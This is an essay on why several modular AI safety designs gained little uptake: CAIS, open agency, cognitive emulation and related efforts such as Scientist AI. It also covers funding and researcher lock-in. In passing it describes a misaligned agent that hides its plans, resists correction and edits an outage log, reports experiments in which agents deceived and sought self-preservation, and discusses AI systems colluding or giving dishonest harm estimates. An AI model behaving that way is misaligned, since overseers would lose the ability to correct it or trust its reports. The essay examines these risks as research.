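# Why AI Services, Cognitive Emulation and Open Agency Designs Gained Little Traction

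## The three designs and what became of them

Comprehensive AI Services, open agency and cognitive emulation are designs for advanced artificial intelligence that researchers proposed between 2019 and 2023. Each divides the work of an intelligent system among bounded parts that people can direct and check, instead of relying on a single powerful system that plans and acts on its own. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, proposed Comprehensive AI Services at the University of Oxford and later added the open agency model. David Dalrymple, a researcher who publishes under the name davidad, developed a more mathematical version of open agency. Cognitive emulation came from Conjecture, a startup in London. People who work on AI safety discussed these ideas at some length, but few tried to build them, and the AI industry pursued other designs.

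The industry's approach uses language models. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text, and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. On its own, it only turns a prompt into an output, so engineers surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and sets the order of its work. If the scaffold lets the model pursue a task over many steps, using tools and choosing each action based on earlier results, the model and scaffold together form an agent.

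### One agent in charge of everything

Suppose a hospital needs a new plan for its power supply. It has a grid connection, two ageing diesel generators and a roof that could hold solar panels. Its operating theatres cannot go without electricity for more than a few seconds. The simplest way to use a very capable AI would be to tell one agent to keep the hospital powered at a reasonable cost. The agent would study past demand, choose equipment, deal with suppliers and eventually operate the switches itself.

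The worry is that such an agent might pursue the wrong goal. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network until its behaviour looks right, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what goal it has learned. If the agent has learned to keep the outage log empty, it will behave perfectly only until it can edit the log, provided that keeping the power on is the easiest way to keep the log empty until then. Almost any long-running goal is also easier to reach with more money, more control and no off switch, so an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide its plans and resist correction. Experiments have since shown that AI agents can deceive people and pursue goals that no operator specified, including self-preservation.

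The hospital example carries no real risk of global catastrophe, and Drexler, davidad and Conjecture had in mind systems at or beyond human ability, working on far larger problems. But the example is large enough to show the parts of each design.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's first design is built from AI services. LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish much of their work, defines an AI service as a system that does a particular task, with limits on the result it delivers, the resources it uses and the time it takes. This differs from an agent that pursues open-ended goals for as long as it runs.

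In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that a growing collection of such services could do everything people expected of a superintelligent agent. The hospital's engineers would use one service to forecast demand, another to draw up possible layouts, another to estimate costs and another to check each layout against the electrical code. Each service takes an input, uses its allotted computing time, returns a result and stops. The engineers would combine the results and make the decisions.

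They will eventually need something that no existing service provides, such as a forecast of how batteries age in a hot plant room. So Drexler included a service that develops new ones. It would gather data, train and test a battery forecaster, and hand it over. This service makes the collection "comprehensive". In his view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, so the collection as a whole can be general though no single service needs to be.

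Drexler used the same idea to answer an older fear, that an AI might rewrite itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human ability. He also expected fast improvement, but thought it would come from research and development, where AI tools speed up the work of making better AI tools. The gains spread over many separate systems, and no agent has to modify itself. People can guide and monitor this process from outside the central research loop, so oversight need not slow it down much.

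Drexler accepted that deep learning produces opaque systems and might continue to, so he sought to control services from the outside by limiting the information they receive, the resources they can use and the kind of output they may return. His model case was machine translation, where a system may draw on a great deal of knowledge about the world and still only translate. He treated planning the same way, using engineering design as his example. A large design task breaks up into smaller tasks that do not need an agent, and people add value by reviewing the intermediate results.

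Any plan of this sort faces a well-known dilemma. If every service stays narrow, the collection may lack whatever makes general intelligence so powerful. If one service, most obviously the one that develops other services, is general enough to make up for this, the original worry applies to that service. Drexler held that high intelligence does not imply broad goals, and that improving a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The disagreement is therefore about whether a very capable system reliably stays within the task it receives. Drexler left the question open, listing the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a collection of services as a topic for further study. He also wrote that services would bring ample risks of their own and could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that they "mitigate but do not solve" the control problem.

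Drexler offered Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS, both as a description of how AI development already worked in 2019 and as advice to keep it that way. Judging its record therefore means asking both whether the description came true and whether people built the design.

### Two versions of open agency

By 2022 language models could write plausible plans on request, which CAIS could not take for granted. Drexler built his open agency model around this ability in 2022 and set it out in full in 2023. In this design, generative models propose many different plans, other models criticise them, and people choose among the plans or send them back for revision. Separate agents then carry out the approved plans, with budgets, schedules and reports.

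At the hospital, the engineers would give several models the site drawings, the demand figures and the budget, and ask for twenty plans. One plan might replace the generators, another might combine batteries with solar panels, and a third might add a second grid connection. Critic models would then look for faults, such as a flood stopping fuel deliveries or the batteries needing replacement in the ninth year. The hospital's managers would pick a plan, ask for changes and approve it. One agent would then buy the equipment, another would schedule the installation, and a separate system would audit both.

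Drexler expected several safety benefits from this design. Plans are written in words that the next component has to act on, and if a plan is badly explained, that is a good reason to reject it. Goals are given as prompts, so people can change a goal by writing a different prompt, whereas a goal-driven agent might resist the change. Tasks have limits on time and money. People also continue to direct the work, whereas they might have only one chance to set a dominant agent's goal. Drexler was counting on the design to tolerate faults, so that components that *usually* do roughly what people intend would be good enough.

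Drexler's open agency model describes roles, and one large, highly capable AI model could in principle fill them all, so the design does not call for small or simple models. Drexler also did not want to split up every task. A single agent may be the sensible choice for playing a board game or driving a car. The open agency model fits slower jobs that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and the hospital's power supply is a job of this kind.

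People have limited control over a plan if they only choose among finished ones. A single choice from four billion plans conveys about 32 bits of information about what the chooser wants, since 2 to the power of 32 is roughly four billion. A useful plan contains thousands of bytes, so nearly all of its content comes from the AI model. If people instead compared two drafts at a time and the AI model revised after each comparison, the same four billion drafts could yield up to two billion bits. Drexler's open agency design allows this, since it lets evaluation guide revision. The calculation suggests that repeated feedback and revision matter more than the final choice.

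The second version of open agency is more demanding. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), davidad separated three activities: learning a model of the world and finding out what people want, planning with that model, and acting in real time. He compared this with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns a model of a game and plans with it. The Open Agency Architecture (OAA) also requires a proof that a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is acceptable.

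For the hospital the work would begin long before anyone discussed generators:

1. AI services that davidad called modellers draft a formal description of the grid, the weather, the equipment and the wards. The engineers review it roughly as programmers review code.
2. Other services, the elicitors, help doctors, managers and neighbours state what they want in the same formal language. Some elicitors look for scenarios that satisfy everything on the list and that people would still hate, such as a plan that protects the theatres by cutting the heating in the maternity ward.
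3. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, searches for good policies inside the model, while a verified simulator searches for ways in which each policy could fail.
4. A bargaining program works out how good each policy is for each group and selects one that no group could improve on without a loss to another. The groups read reports on it and decide together whether to deploy it.
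5. The policy in charge delegates quick jobs, such as starting a generator when the voltage drops, to narrow policies with very short time horizons.

The proof is the unusual part. An ordinary forecast assigns one probability to each event. davidad instead wanted a world-model made of a whole set of probability distributions, for cases where people do not know the right probabilities. In simplified form, if $C$ is that set and $S$ is the event that the specification holds, a policy $\pi$ passes when

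$$\min_{P \in C} P_{\pi}(S) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

that is, when even the least favourable distribution in the set keeps the chance of a violation below some small limit $\varepsilon$.

In an invented example, the hospital's limit on the yearly chance of a blackout is 0.5%. The chance of a long grid failure in a given year is between 10% and 30%, and the chance that the generators then fail to start is between 1% and 3%. The two are independent. An ordinary calculation using the midpoints gives a 0.4% chance of a blackout (0.2 × 0.02), so it accepts the plan. OAA uses the worst case, 0.9% (0.3 × 0.03), so it rejects the plan. A second, independent set of equally reliable generators would lower the worst case to 0.027%, and the plan would pass.

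davidad stated the assumptions behind all this with unusual care. People would have to be able to understand a world-model accurate enough for the job. There would have to be some set of features, intelligible to people, that keeps catastrophe unlikely as long as a policy holds all of them near zero. Proof-checking would have to become feasible for policies that AI has trained, with AI speeding up the check but never able to affect whether it is correct. And it would have to be possible to limit a policy's time horizon so that it does not lock the world into its choices. He was confident of the last and called the others plausible. If one of them failed, he expected people to notice before deployment, which would make the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe".

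A commenter on davidad's post raised two difficulties while trying to summarise it. Finding such a policy may amount to building and aligning a general AI in the first place, and any system able to find it could also exploit gaps in the theorem. The design partly addresses this, since the search can be untrusted as long as the checker is sound, but it offers less protection if the gap is in the world-model.

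The two versions of open agency differ most in how a plan is approved. In Drexler's, critics and people read the plan and judge it. In davidad's OAA, software must first prove that the policy meets a formal specification, and people then vote. Drexler's version can start with existing models, and he remarked that people already use AI this way when they plan a trip, whereas OAA needs a world-model that nobody has. Drexler's version could fail because tired readers approve a persuasive but bad plan, while OAA is more likely to fail because a valid proof relies on a model that leaves something out.

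### Cognitive emulation

Drexler accepted opaque parts as long as the roles and boundaries around them were clear, but Conjecture wanted to remove as much of the opacity as possible. It set out this idea in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). If an AI played chess well, Conjecture wanted it to do so "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Cognitive emulation copies only the steps of human reasoning, in a form that people can follow. Whole brain emulation would instead copy the physical workings of a brain, and people would trust the copy because of where it came from.

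Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why. It expected some Magic to be unavoidable, so it aimed to use little of it and keep track of where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code that lacks the usual memory guarantees. Conjecture also proposed testing whether a system is a cognitive emulation by substituting it for the humans in any safety scheme that relies on them. If this breaks the scheme or drastically changes how it behaves, the system is not a cognitive emulation.

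At the hospital, someone would first write down how an experienced power engineer does the job. The engineer lists the equipment that must never lose power, adds up its demand, applies a safety margin, sizes the generators, checks that there is fuel for two days and compares the costs. Each step becomes a module. Ordinary code can do the addition, but extracting a generator's rating from an old maintenance report might need a language model trained only for that. If the final figure looks odd, an engineer can open the record, find that a module misread 440 kilowatts as 400, correct it and rerun the later steps.

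Conjecture's second description, *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023), explained more clearly what the company meant to leave out. Conjecture would use language models sparingly, and would not build autonomous agents or train a whole system end to end. A person would work with a "meta-system" that builds a reliable module for any task a human can do. Conjecture expected this to replace the danger of misaligned AI with the more familiar danger of people misusing a tool.

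The next year, the company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, described the method more specifically in *Conjecture* (2024), a post on the company's first two years. It would use hybrids of language models and ordinary software. Engineers would break a mental task into primitive steps, get each step to run with perfect accuracy, and then combine the steps. Perfect accuracy matters because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of a hundred about 37%. Leahy wrote that a cognitive emulation that can do a task once can do it any number of times without fault. He gave no measurements to support this, so it is best read as the goal of the work.

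Conjecture acknowledged that cognitive emulation was a slower path to general AI. It compared the situation with chess, where AlphaZero taught itself the game and became far stronger than Deep Blue, which had needed a lot of specialised human work. Conjecture kept most technical details private, saying that other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could, and readers soon complained that the proposal was vague.

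### Conjecture from 2022 to 2026

Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 with venture capital. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built some of the first openly available language models. Cognitive emulation was not yet the plan. LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists the research directions as new ways of reasoning about language models, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a network) and the history and philosophy of alignment. Leahy dated the first hints of cognitive emulation to late summer 2022 and wrote that the company needed another year of work after the first outline to be sure of it. By February 2024 the staff had grown from seven to twenty, and Conjecture was "all in" and working with its first business customers.

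In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) introduced a new term, "cognitive software", for programs that do the kind of job one could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper. The roadmap kept much of the earlier thinking. Leahy and Alfour complained that engineers can test each part of a conventional program in isolation but cannot do so with a neural network, and they wanted AI systems that people develop, test and maintain as software. The method's inventors had hoped it would help the world through the arrival of superhuman AI. The tutorials that Conjecture published that month for a product named Tactics covered more modest uses, showing users how to build a text-based game and a simple web application.

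Connor Leahy, who led Conjecture, announced in March 2026 that the project was coming to an end. He moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already advised that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. His ControlAI profile page lists him as US Executive Director and gives policy as his current focus. Conjecture was the only organisation with a team devoted to cognitive emulation, so no organisation is now known to be pursuing the design.

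### The record up to late 2026

"Traction" here means the uptake of a design, measured by the systems people built to it, the people working on it, the later work that uses it, and its deployment. A design may do well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, it may have a busy research team but no users, or supply ideas to many products even though no one has built a complete system to it.

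| Design | Systems built to it | People working on it | Later work that uses it | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS (2019) | None known | Drexler; no dedicated team known | Drexler's own open agency model | None known under that name |
| Open Agency Architecture (2022) | A roadmap for a prototype in May 2023; no complete system known | davidad, then the Safeguarded AI programme | Safeguarded AI; *Gaia Network*, a related proposal | None known |
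| Open agency model (2023) | None known | Drexler; no dedicated team known | Writing on safer scaffolds for language models | None known under that name |
| Cognitive emulation (2023) | Hybrids of language models and software at Conjecture; none known to meet the full design | Conjecture, with 20 staff in early 2024; project closing in 2026 | Conjecture's "cognitive software" | First business customers in early 2024 |

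Companies do not publish everything they build, so "None known" does not mean that none exist. Still, no row contains a complete system in public use.

The record of OAA is fuller than that of Drexler's two designs, but its largest result, Safeguarded AI, does not have "OAA" in its title. In December 2023 *Gaia Network*, a proposal for reaching OAA by gradual steps, said that davidad's design had been gaining traction. LessWrong's *Open Agency Architecture* lists an organisation, Atlas Computing, that was to house the work. In March 2024 davidad added a note to his original post saying that he no longer used "OAA" as a proper name and that his plan for Safeguarded AI had largely replaced the early draft. But he still regarded Safeguarded AI as *an* open agency architecture. Safeguarded AI was a research programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, which changed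 the programme's course in 2025.

CAIS has held up better as a description than as a prescription, since businesses do buy many bounded AI services, such as translation, whether or not Drexler's work influenced them. In 2023, Drexler compared his earlier account with the new language models. Much of today's agent software has separate steps for planning, checking and acting, which resembles the open agency model but may not derive from it. Cognitive emulation has left the least behind, mainly the 2024 roadmap and whatever Conjecture's customers kept using.

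## Why missing demonstrations and small budgets do not settle the question

The usual explanation for this record is that nobody showed any of the designs working. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Researchers and companies adopt a design only if somebody has shown that it works.
2. Nobody has shown that CAIS, either version of open agency or cognitive emulation works.
3. So researchers and companies did not adopt them.

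The conclusion follows only if a design cannot catch on without a demonstration. If demonstrations merely made adoption more likely, a design without one could still catch on for some other reason.

Nobody has shown the designs working, and OAA appeared without even a small example. Its worst-case check has to be strict enough to reject dangerous policies but loose enough to let useful ones through. A commenter on davidad's post argued that if this balance is possible, a toy problem should be enough to show it. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

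The claim about what researchers and companies adopt is weaker, because "adopt" can mean either deploying a design or working on it. A hospital that buys software to control its generators will want to see it run first. A researcher choosing a project cannot require a demonstration, since somebody has to do the work before there is anything to demonstrate. Researchers worked on language models before anyone had shown that the models could do much. So the standard explanation accounts fairly well for why no business deployed these designs, but not for why so few people worked on them.

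### Cause or result

A demonstration takes people and time, and people tend to join projects that already have something to show. Suppose two designs are equally good and each needs ten person-years of work before it has a convincing prototype. Design A starts with five researchers and design B with two. After two years A has its prototype, and one of B's researchers leaves to join A. B still needs six person-years of work and has one researcher left, so its prototype is six years away. Anyone comparing the two in the third year would conclude that A was the better idea, even though they are equally good. B has no prototype because too few people worked on it, and it then lost one of them because it had no prototype.

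In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Drexler described a loop of this kind, which he called "spiral causation". He thought claims of impossibility had started it in this case. He also wrote of "unitary-agent social proof", by which he meant that people pictured advanced AI as a single agent partly because everyone around them did. He thought the worst of this was over, since interest in systems made of many parts was growing. The neglected ideas were his own, so he had a reason to prefer this explanation to one based on flaws in the ideas.

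Vladimir Nesov, another participant in those discussions, thought that people had tried arrangements of diverse, competing and flawed systems in many contexts. Such arrangements often fail, he wrote, and so they look neglected, "but not for want of trying". If he is right, a missing demonstration is real evidence against a design. Drexler replied that what works depends greatly on how capable the parts are, in which case failures with weak parts are little guide to what strong parts could do. A record of failed attempts would help to decide between these views, but there are no known attempts at CAIS or Drexler's open agency model.

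The standard explanation is incomplete because it does not explain why nobody built a demonstration. Perhaps language models drew the researchers away, or general models made the planned parts pointless, or the designs were too vague for anyone to build. Each of these rival explanations needs testing.

### Three tests for a rival explanation

A cause has to come before its effect, so the timing of any proposed explanation has to be checked separately for each design. Drexler published CAIS in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that drew wide attention. Interest in language models therefore cannot explain why the first readers had a mixed response to CAIS. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), published on 12 January, a blogger who had talked with Drexler several times found the ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. Conjecture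 published cognitive emulation in 2023, when language models were already famous, so the timing allows that explanation for cognitive emulation.

A good explanation should also distinguish the designs that stalled from the ideas that spread. Cognitive emulation was only a forum post, but so was OAA, which led to a government research programme. Davidad also had no working system when he published OAA. Every new idea starts without a demonstration, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why some ideas get further than others.

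The last test is whether the outcome would have been different without the supposed cause. Suppose that in 2020 somebody had shown a set of AI services designing a hospital's power supply from start to finish. The leading AI companies might have changed course, or they might have been impressed and still carried on training larger models. Nobody can rerun those years, so this test relies on similar cases and on judgement. People disagree even about what did happen. In the discussion around *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one participant wrote that AI "totally could have gone that way", towards Drexler's modular services, but that the result was three big labs with three big models. Another partly agreed but disputed that AI was heading towards a single huge system.

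### When several causes are each enough

The counterfactual test can also go wrong. Suppose a hospital's generator fails to start during a blackout, and the engineers find that its fuel tank is empty and its starter battery is flat. The generator would still have failed if only one of these faults had been fixed, so applying the test to each fault separately wrongly implies that neither caused the failure.

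Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that more than one cause is present and each is enough to produce the outcome. The remedy is to consider removing causes together as well as one at a time. If the engineers both fill the tank and charge the battery, the generator starts, so the two faults together explain the failure. Timing still matters, because a battery that went flat only on the day after the blackout had nothing to do with the failure.

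Something similar may have happened to cognitive emulation. Conjecture had a small team and a proposal that readers found vague, and fixing only one of these problems might have achieved little. In that case, more money alone would not have saved the design, but the small budget could still be part of the reason it gained little traction.

### Four budgets

Funding is a useful comparison because it is easier to measure than enthusiasm. If small budgets were the main problem, projects with larger budgets should have got noticeably further.

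Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from venture capitalists, or about half a million dollars for each of the 20 or so people who later worked there. But it raised this money before it had settled on cognitive emulation, and its staff spent some of their time on products such as a transcription service. Cognitive emulation therefore received less than the full $10 million.

Safeguarded AI, the programme that grew out of OAA, has a much larger budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is building an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and software along with proofs that they are correct. In May 2026 ARIA narrowed its planned applications to cybersecurity alone because frontier models had advanced faster than it expected. It also cancelled a planned funding call for applications that control physical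 systems, though existing projects continue. One of these projects, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of those supply chains. This work is useful but some way from the complete architecture that davidad described in 2022.

LawZero is a better test of whether funders wait for a demonstration. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, launched the nonprofit in Montreal in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), it had 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That is $2 million per staff member, about four times Conjecture's figure. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had raised more than US$35 million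 by August.

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI, which resembles the open agency designs in one important way. Its core is a model that only predicts. If a task needs an agent, engineers supply the agency in ordinary software around the model, where people can inspect it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, described the design in three stages:

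1. Software sorts the training material into facts and claims. If a brochure promises that a generator starts in eight seconds, the dataset records that the manufacturer said so. It does not record that the generator starts in eight seconds.
2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is, given all of this evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions, so it should have no reason to steer events. For harder questions, a second component suggests intermediate statements, much like the steps of an argument, and the predictor judges each of them.
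3. A guardrail checks each answer before release, using the predictor's own estimate of harm.

The guardrail compares two probabilities of a harmful event $H$, one if the system releases its answer and one if it withholds it. It withholds the answer when

$$\operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and people choose the threshold $\alpha$. For example, if releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would keep the answer to itself.

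This only works if the predictor is honest about harm. A predictor with a hidden goal could report that everything was safe. Bengio and colleagues therefore tried to limit the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, which they defined as one that raises the risk of $H$ beyond a set limit even behind the guardrail. Their theorem is

$$\nu_t(A) \le C_{\text{bad}} \, R_{\text{shell}}$$

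Here $\nu_t(A)$ is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step $t$. Before training, the possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group, and training can multiply that share by no more than a thousand, then $\nu_t(A)$ is at most one in a million.

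Bengio and colleagues expect the dangerous share to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, harming 100 users over 100 critical turns each would require the predictor to misjudge 10,000 turns in the same direction. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. A predictor with a hidden goal would make correlated errors, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that training does not favor hidden goals.

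The theorem is a short calculation, and the difficulty lies in its assumptions. Neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a low estimate of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove the estimate right. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting software must do but do not provide a finished algorithm, and they leave much of the experimental testing to future work.

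LawZero's funding grew before it had a finished product. By July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its managers had not decided what the eventual product would be, but they wanted to start with a guardrail for existing models. In September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, several times what it had started with. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described Scientist AI as a system researchers were building.

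Two governments committed a large sum to a design that nobody had yet shown to work at full scale. Bengio's reputation probably helped, and so did national interest, since Canada's AI minister praised the project for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity". Conjecture could not offer as much of either.

Private investors can be even less willing to wait for results before investing. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris to pursue an alternative. AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). This was about a hundred times what Conjecture raised in 2022, although AMI had not yet invented the technology it promised.

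| Organisation | Design | Money | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Cognitive emulation | About US$10m in 2022 | First business customers; no known complete system; project closing in 2026 |
| ARIA | Safeguarded AI, which grew out of OAA | £59m | Toolkit in development; applications now centred on cybersecurity |
| LawZero | Scientist AI | US$30m at launch; up to C$300m more in September 2026 | A formal safety argument; system still in development |
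| AMI | An alternative to language models | US$1.03bn in March 2026 | Technology still to be invented when it raised the money |

These cases suggest that moderate funding is not enough. Conjecture and ARIA both had enough money to employ teams for several years, but neither produced a complete system of the kind its designers first described. LawZero and AMI provide little evidence yet because they have had little time to spend their largest sums. The four cases are also not entirely independent, since Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA as one of their funders.

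Money is still relevant, because CAIS and Drexler's open agency model never had a dedicated team, and a team costs money. No one has tried these designs with the resources of a leading AI company. Patriquin put OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at US$852 billion, more than 240 times the $3.5 billion at which investors valued AMI that month.

It is also hard to tell whether funding causes traction or results from it. Of the three families of design, OAA has received the most money and has the fullest record, as one would expect if money helps. But davidad published OAA before ARIA funded the programme that grew out of it, so the money was partly a result of interest in his ideas.

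### The objection on the merits

Perhaps the designs got the attention they deserved. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case against AI services most directly in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He argued that any collection of services either lacks "the heart of intelligence" or includes one service that brings back the whole problem of alignment. Even if the services were safe and useful, he added, somebody else's undivided system would become dangerously capable before people could use the services to prevent it. In his view, Drexler was trying to get around the central problem, which researchers needed to solve. If Soares is right, people who passed over these designs were using good judgement, and the neglect needs no other explanation.

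Soares was answering an "Imaginary Eric" and warned readers that he might have misunderstood the real Eric Drexler. davidad later copied the passage into the comments under his OAA post, next to an imitation of Soares that he had generated with GPT-3.5. Drexler replied there and attributed the objection to "GTP-Nate", so he seems to have mistaken Soares's own words for the imitation. He wrote that the objection rested on a confusion between AI services and his separate argument about preventing AI systems from colluding. That argument makes "no assumption that intelligence must be limited". It allows for superintelligent systems because, Drexler argued, collusion between them is fragile under conditions that people can easily arrange. For example, developers can deliberately make the systems different, which makes a large conspiracy harder to sustain.

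Drexler's reply is strongest when there are many different systems. Adam Jermyn, another commenter, thought that copies of the same model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler accepted that copies need careful handling. davidad found Drexler's case convincing for large groups of systems, but thought two superintelligent systems in an unrestricted game would almost certainly collude. Drexler's reply also leaves open whether a single very capable service will stay within its task. For OAA, davidad answered that the dangerous capability would sit in the planning stage, where the formal specification and the proof would keep it under control. He did not mind the charge that OAA gets around the central problem, since he meant it as a temporary measure until there was a more complete solution.

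Some evidence suggests that objections like these affected what people worked on. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whom Drexler quoted, wrote that concerns about collusion had led people to dismiss "many otherwise-promising approaches to AI control". But Soares's objection does not explain the neglect well, because his doubts about interpretability did not keep it from becoming one of the busiest areas of AI safety research. In the same post, he doubted that interpretability would solve the hard problems unless it succeeded wildly, though he was glad to see people work on it.

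## Researchers drawn to large language models

Interpretability researchers had a working system to study, unlike anyone trying to build Drexler's services or davidad's architecture, and each new language model gave them more to examine. The alternatives may also have been neglected because the people who could have built them went to work on language models.

The claim is that people with the right skills chose language models, and that at least some of them would have worked on services, open agency or cognitive emulation if language models had been less attractive. The numbers below leave little doubt about the first part. The second is much harder to establish, because someone who chose language models might otherwise have stayed in computer vision or become a physicist.

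### What the attraction consisted of

AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than a university or a small nonprofit can. But a rich company could also pay people to build AI services, so pay explains why researchers joined companies better than it explains what they did there. Researchers also have some say in what they work on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he can rarely get anybody to work on anything, because researchers work on what they want to.

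The need for computing power ties what researchers study more closely to where they work. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025) put the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said companies were keeping more of their methods secret. Anyone who wants to work on the most capable models therefore has a strong reason to join a company that trains them. This would have mattered for CAIS, which needs very capable components, but it should have mattered less for cognitive emulation, which Conjecture planned to build largely from ordinary software.

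Language models also gave researchers a shared object to experiment on. A student can download one, test an idea in an afternoon and publish the code, and a student elsewhere can repeat the experiment on the same model. To test OAA on a hospital's power supply, the student would first have to build a formal model of the hospital, which nobody else would have. This difference shows up in what people publish. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), part of a yearly attempt to list all current work in the field, has 44 entries for research on sparse coding, a method of breaking a network's internal activity into separate features, and five for "Guaranteed-Safe AI", the category that covers OAA and similar designs.

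Experiments on language models that many researchers share give quick feedback, which attracts more people. In 2025 researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it deceptive or hostile in unrelated situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Within the year, Arb Research estimated that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people were working on it full time, and listed 17 results. A year earlier, two years after davidad's post, the estimate for the whole family of designs around OAA had been the same.

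Finally, work on language models offered a recognised career. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes a list of more than 45 project ideas in interpretability, so a newcomer could pick one and start. After finishing a paper, they could apply to many employers. Arb Research counted 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone. Cognitive emulation had one employer, Conjecture, which kept most technical details private, so outsiders could not do much work on it before being hired.

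### How a lead sustains itself

Several of these attractions grow as more researchers join, because they write more tools, find more errors in each other's work and create more jobs for the next arrivals. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed that it can lock an economy into a technology that is not the best available.

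An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), begins with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they drive on both. Once enough drivers favor one side, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the wrong moment, everyone else joins them. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it would be a mistake to say it won because it was better.

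The model itself has two technologies, A and B, and people who arrive one at a time and choose between them for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Take someone who prefers A. This person values A at $a + r n_A$ and B at $b + r n_B$. Here $a$ and $b$ are the person's own opinions of the two technologies, with $a$ larger than $b$. The numbers of people who have already chosen each are $n_A$ and $n_B$, and $r$ is the benefit that each of them adds. The person chooses B in spite of preferring A as soon as

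$$n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{r}$$

Suppose a researcher prefers an alternative design, such as cognitive emulation, to language models. To this researcher, working on the alternative is worth 12 plus 0.1 for each person already there, and working on language models is worth 8 plus 0.1 for each person already there. The researcher chooses language models once the people working on them outnumber those on the alternative by more than (12 − 8)/0.1 = 40. With 10 people on the alternative and 51 on language models, the two options are worth 13 and 13.1, so the researcher works on language models while still thinking the alternative is the better idea.

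Suppose language models have 200 researchers who all share this opinion, and the alternative has none. Each researcher gets 28 (8 + 20). If they all moved together, each would get 32, but anyone who moves alone gets 12.1, so nobody moves. Eighty of them would have to leave at once before the next person would want to follow. A small bonus for working on the alternative would change nothing, which is what Arthur meant when he wrote that such outcomes are hard to shift with ordinary subsidies. Expectations can make this worse, because a student who believes that everyone else will choose language models has a reason to choose them even before they have a lead.

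The example leaves out how language models got their lead. If everyone had preferred the alternative from the start, the first researcher would have chosen it, the second would have had even more reason to, and language models would never have got started. Someone had to begin with a different opinion, and in the history of AI, companies did. They saw that language models could be made into products and hired people to make them.

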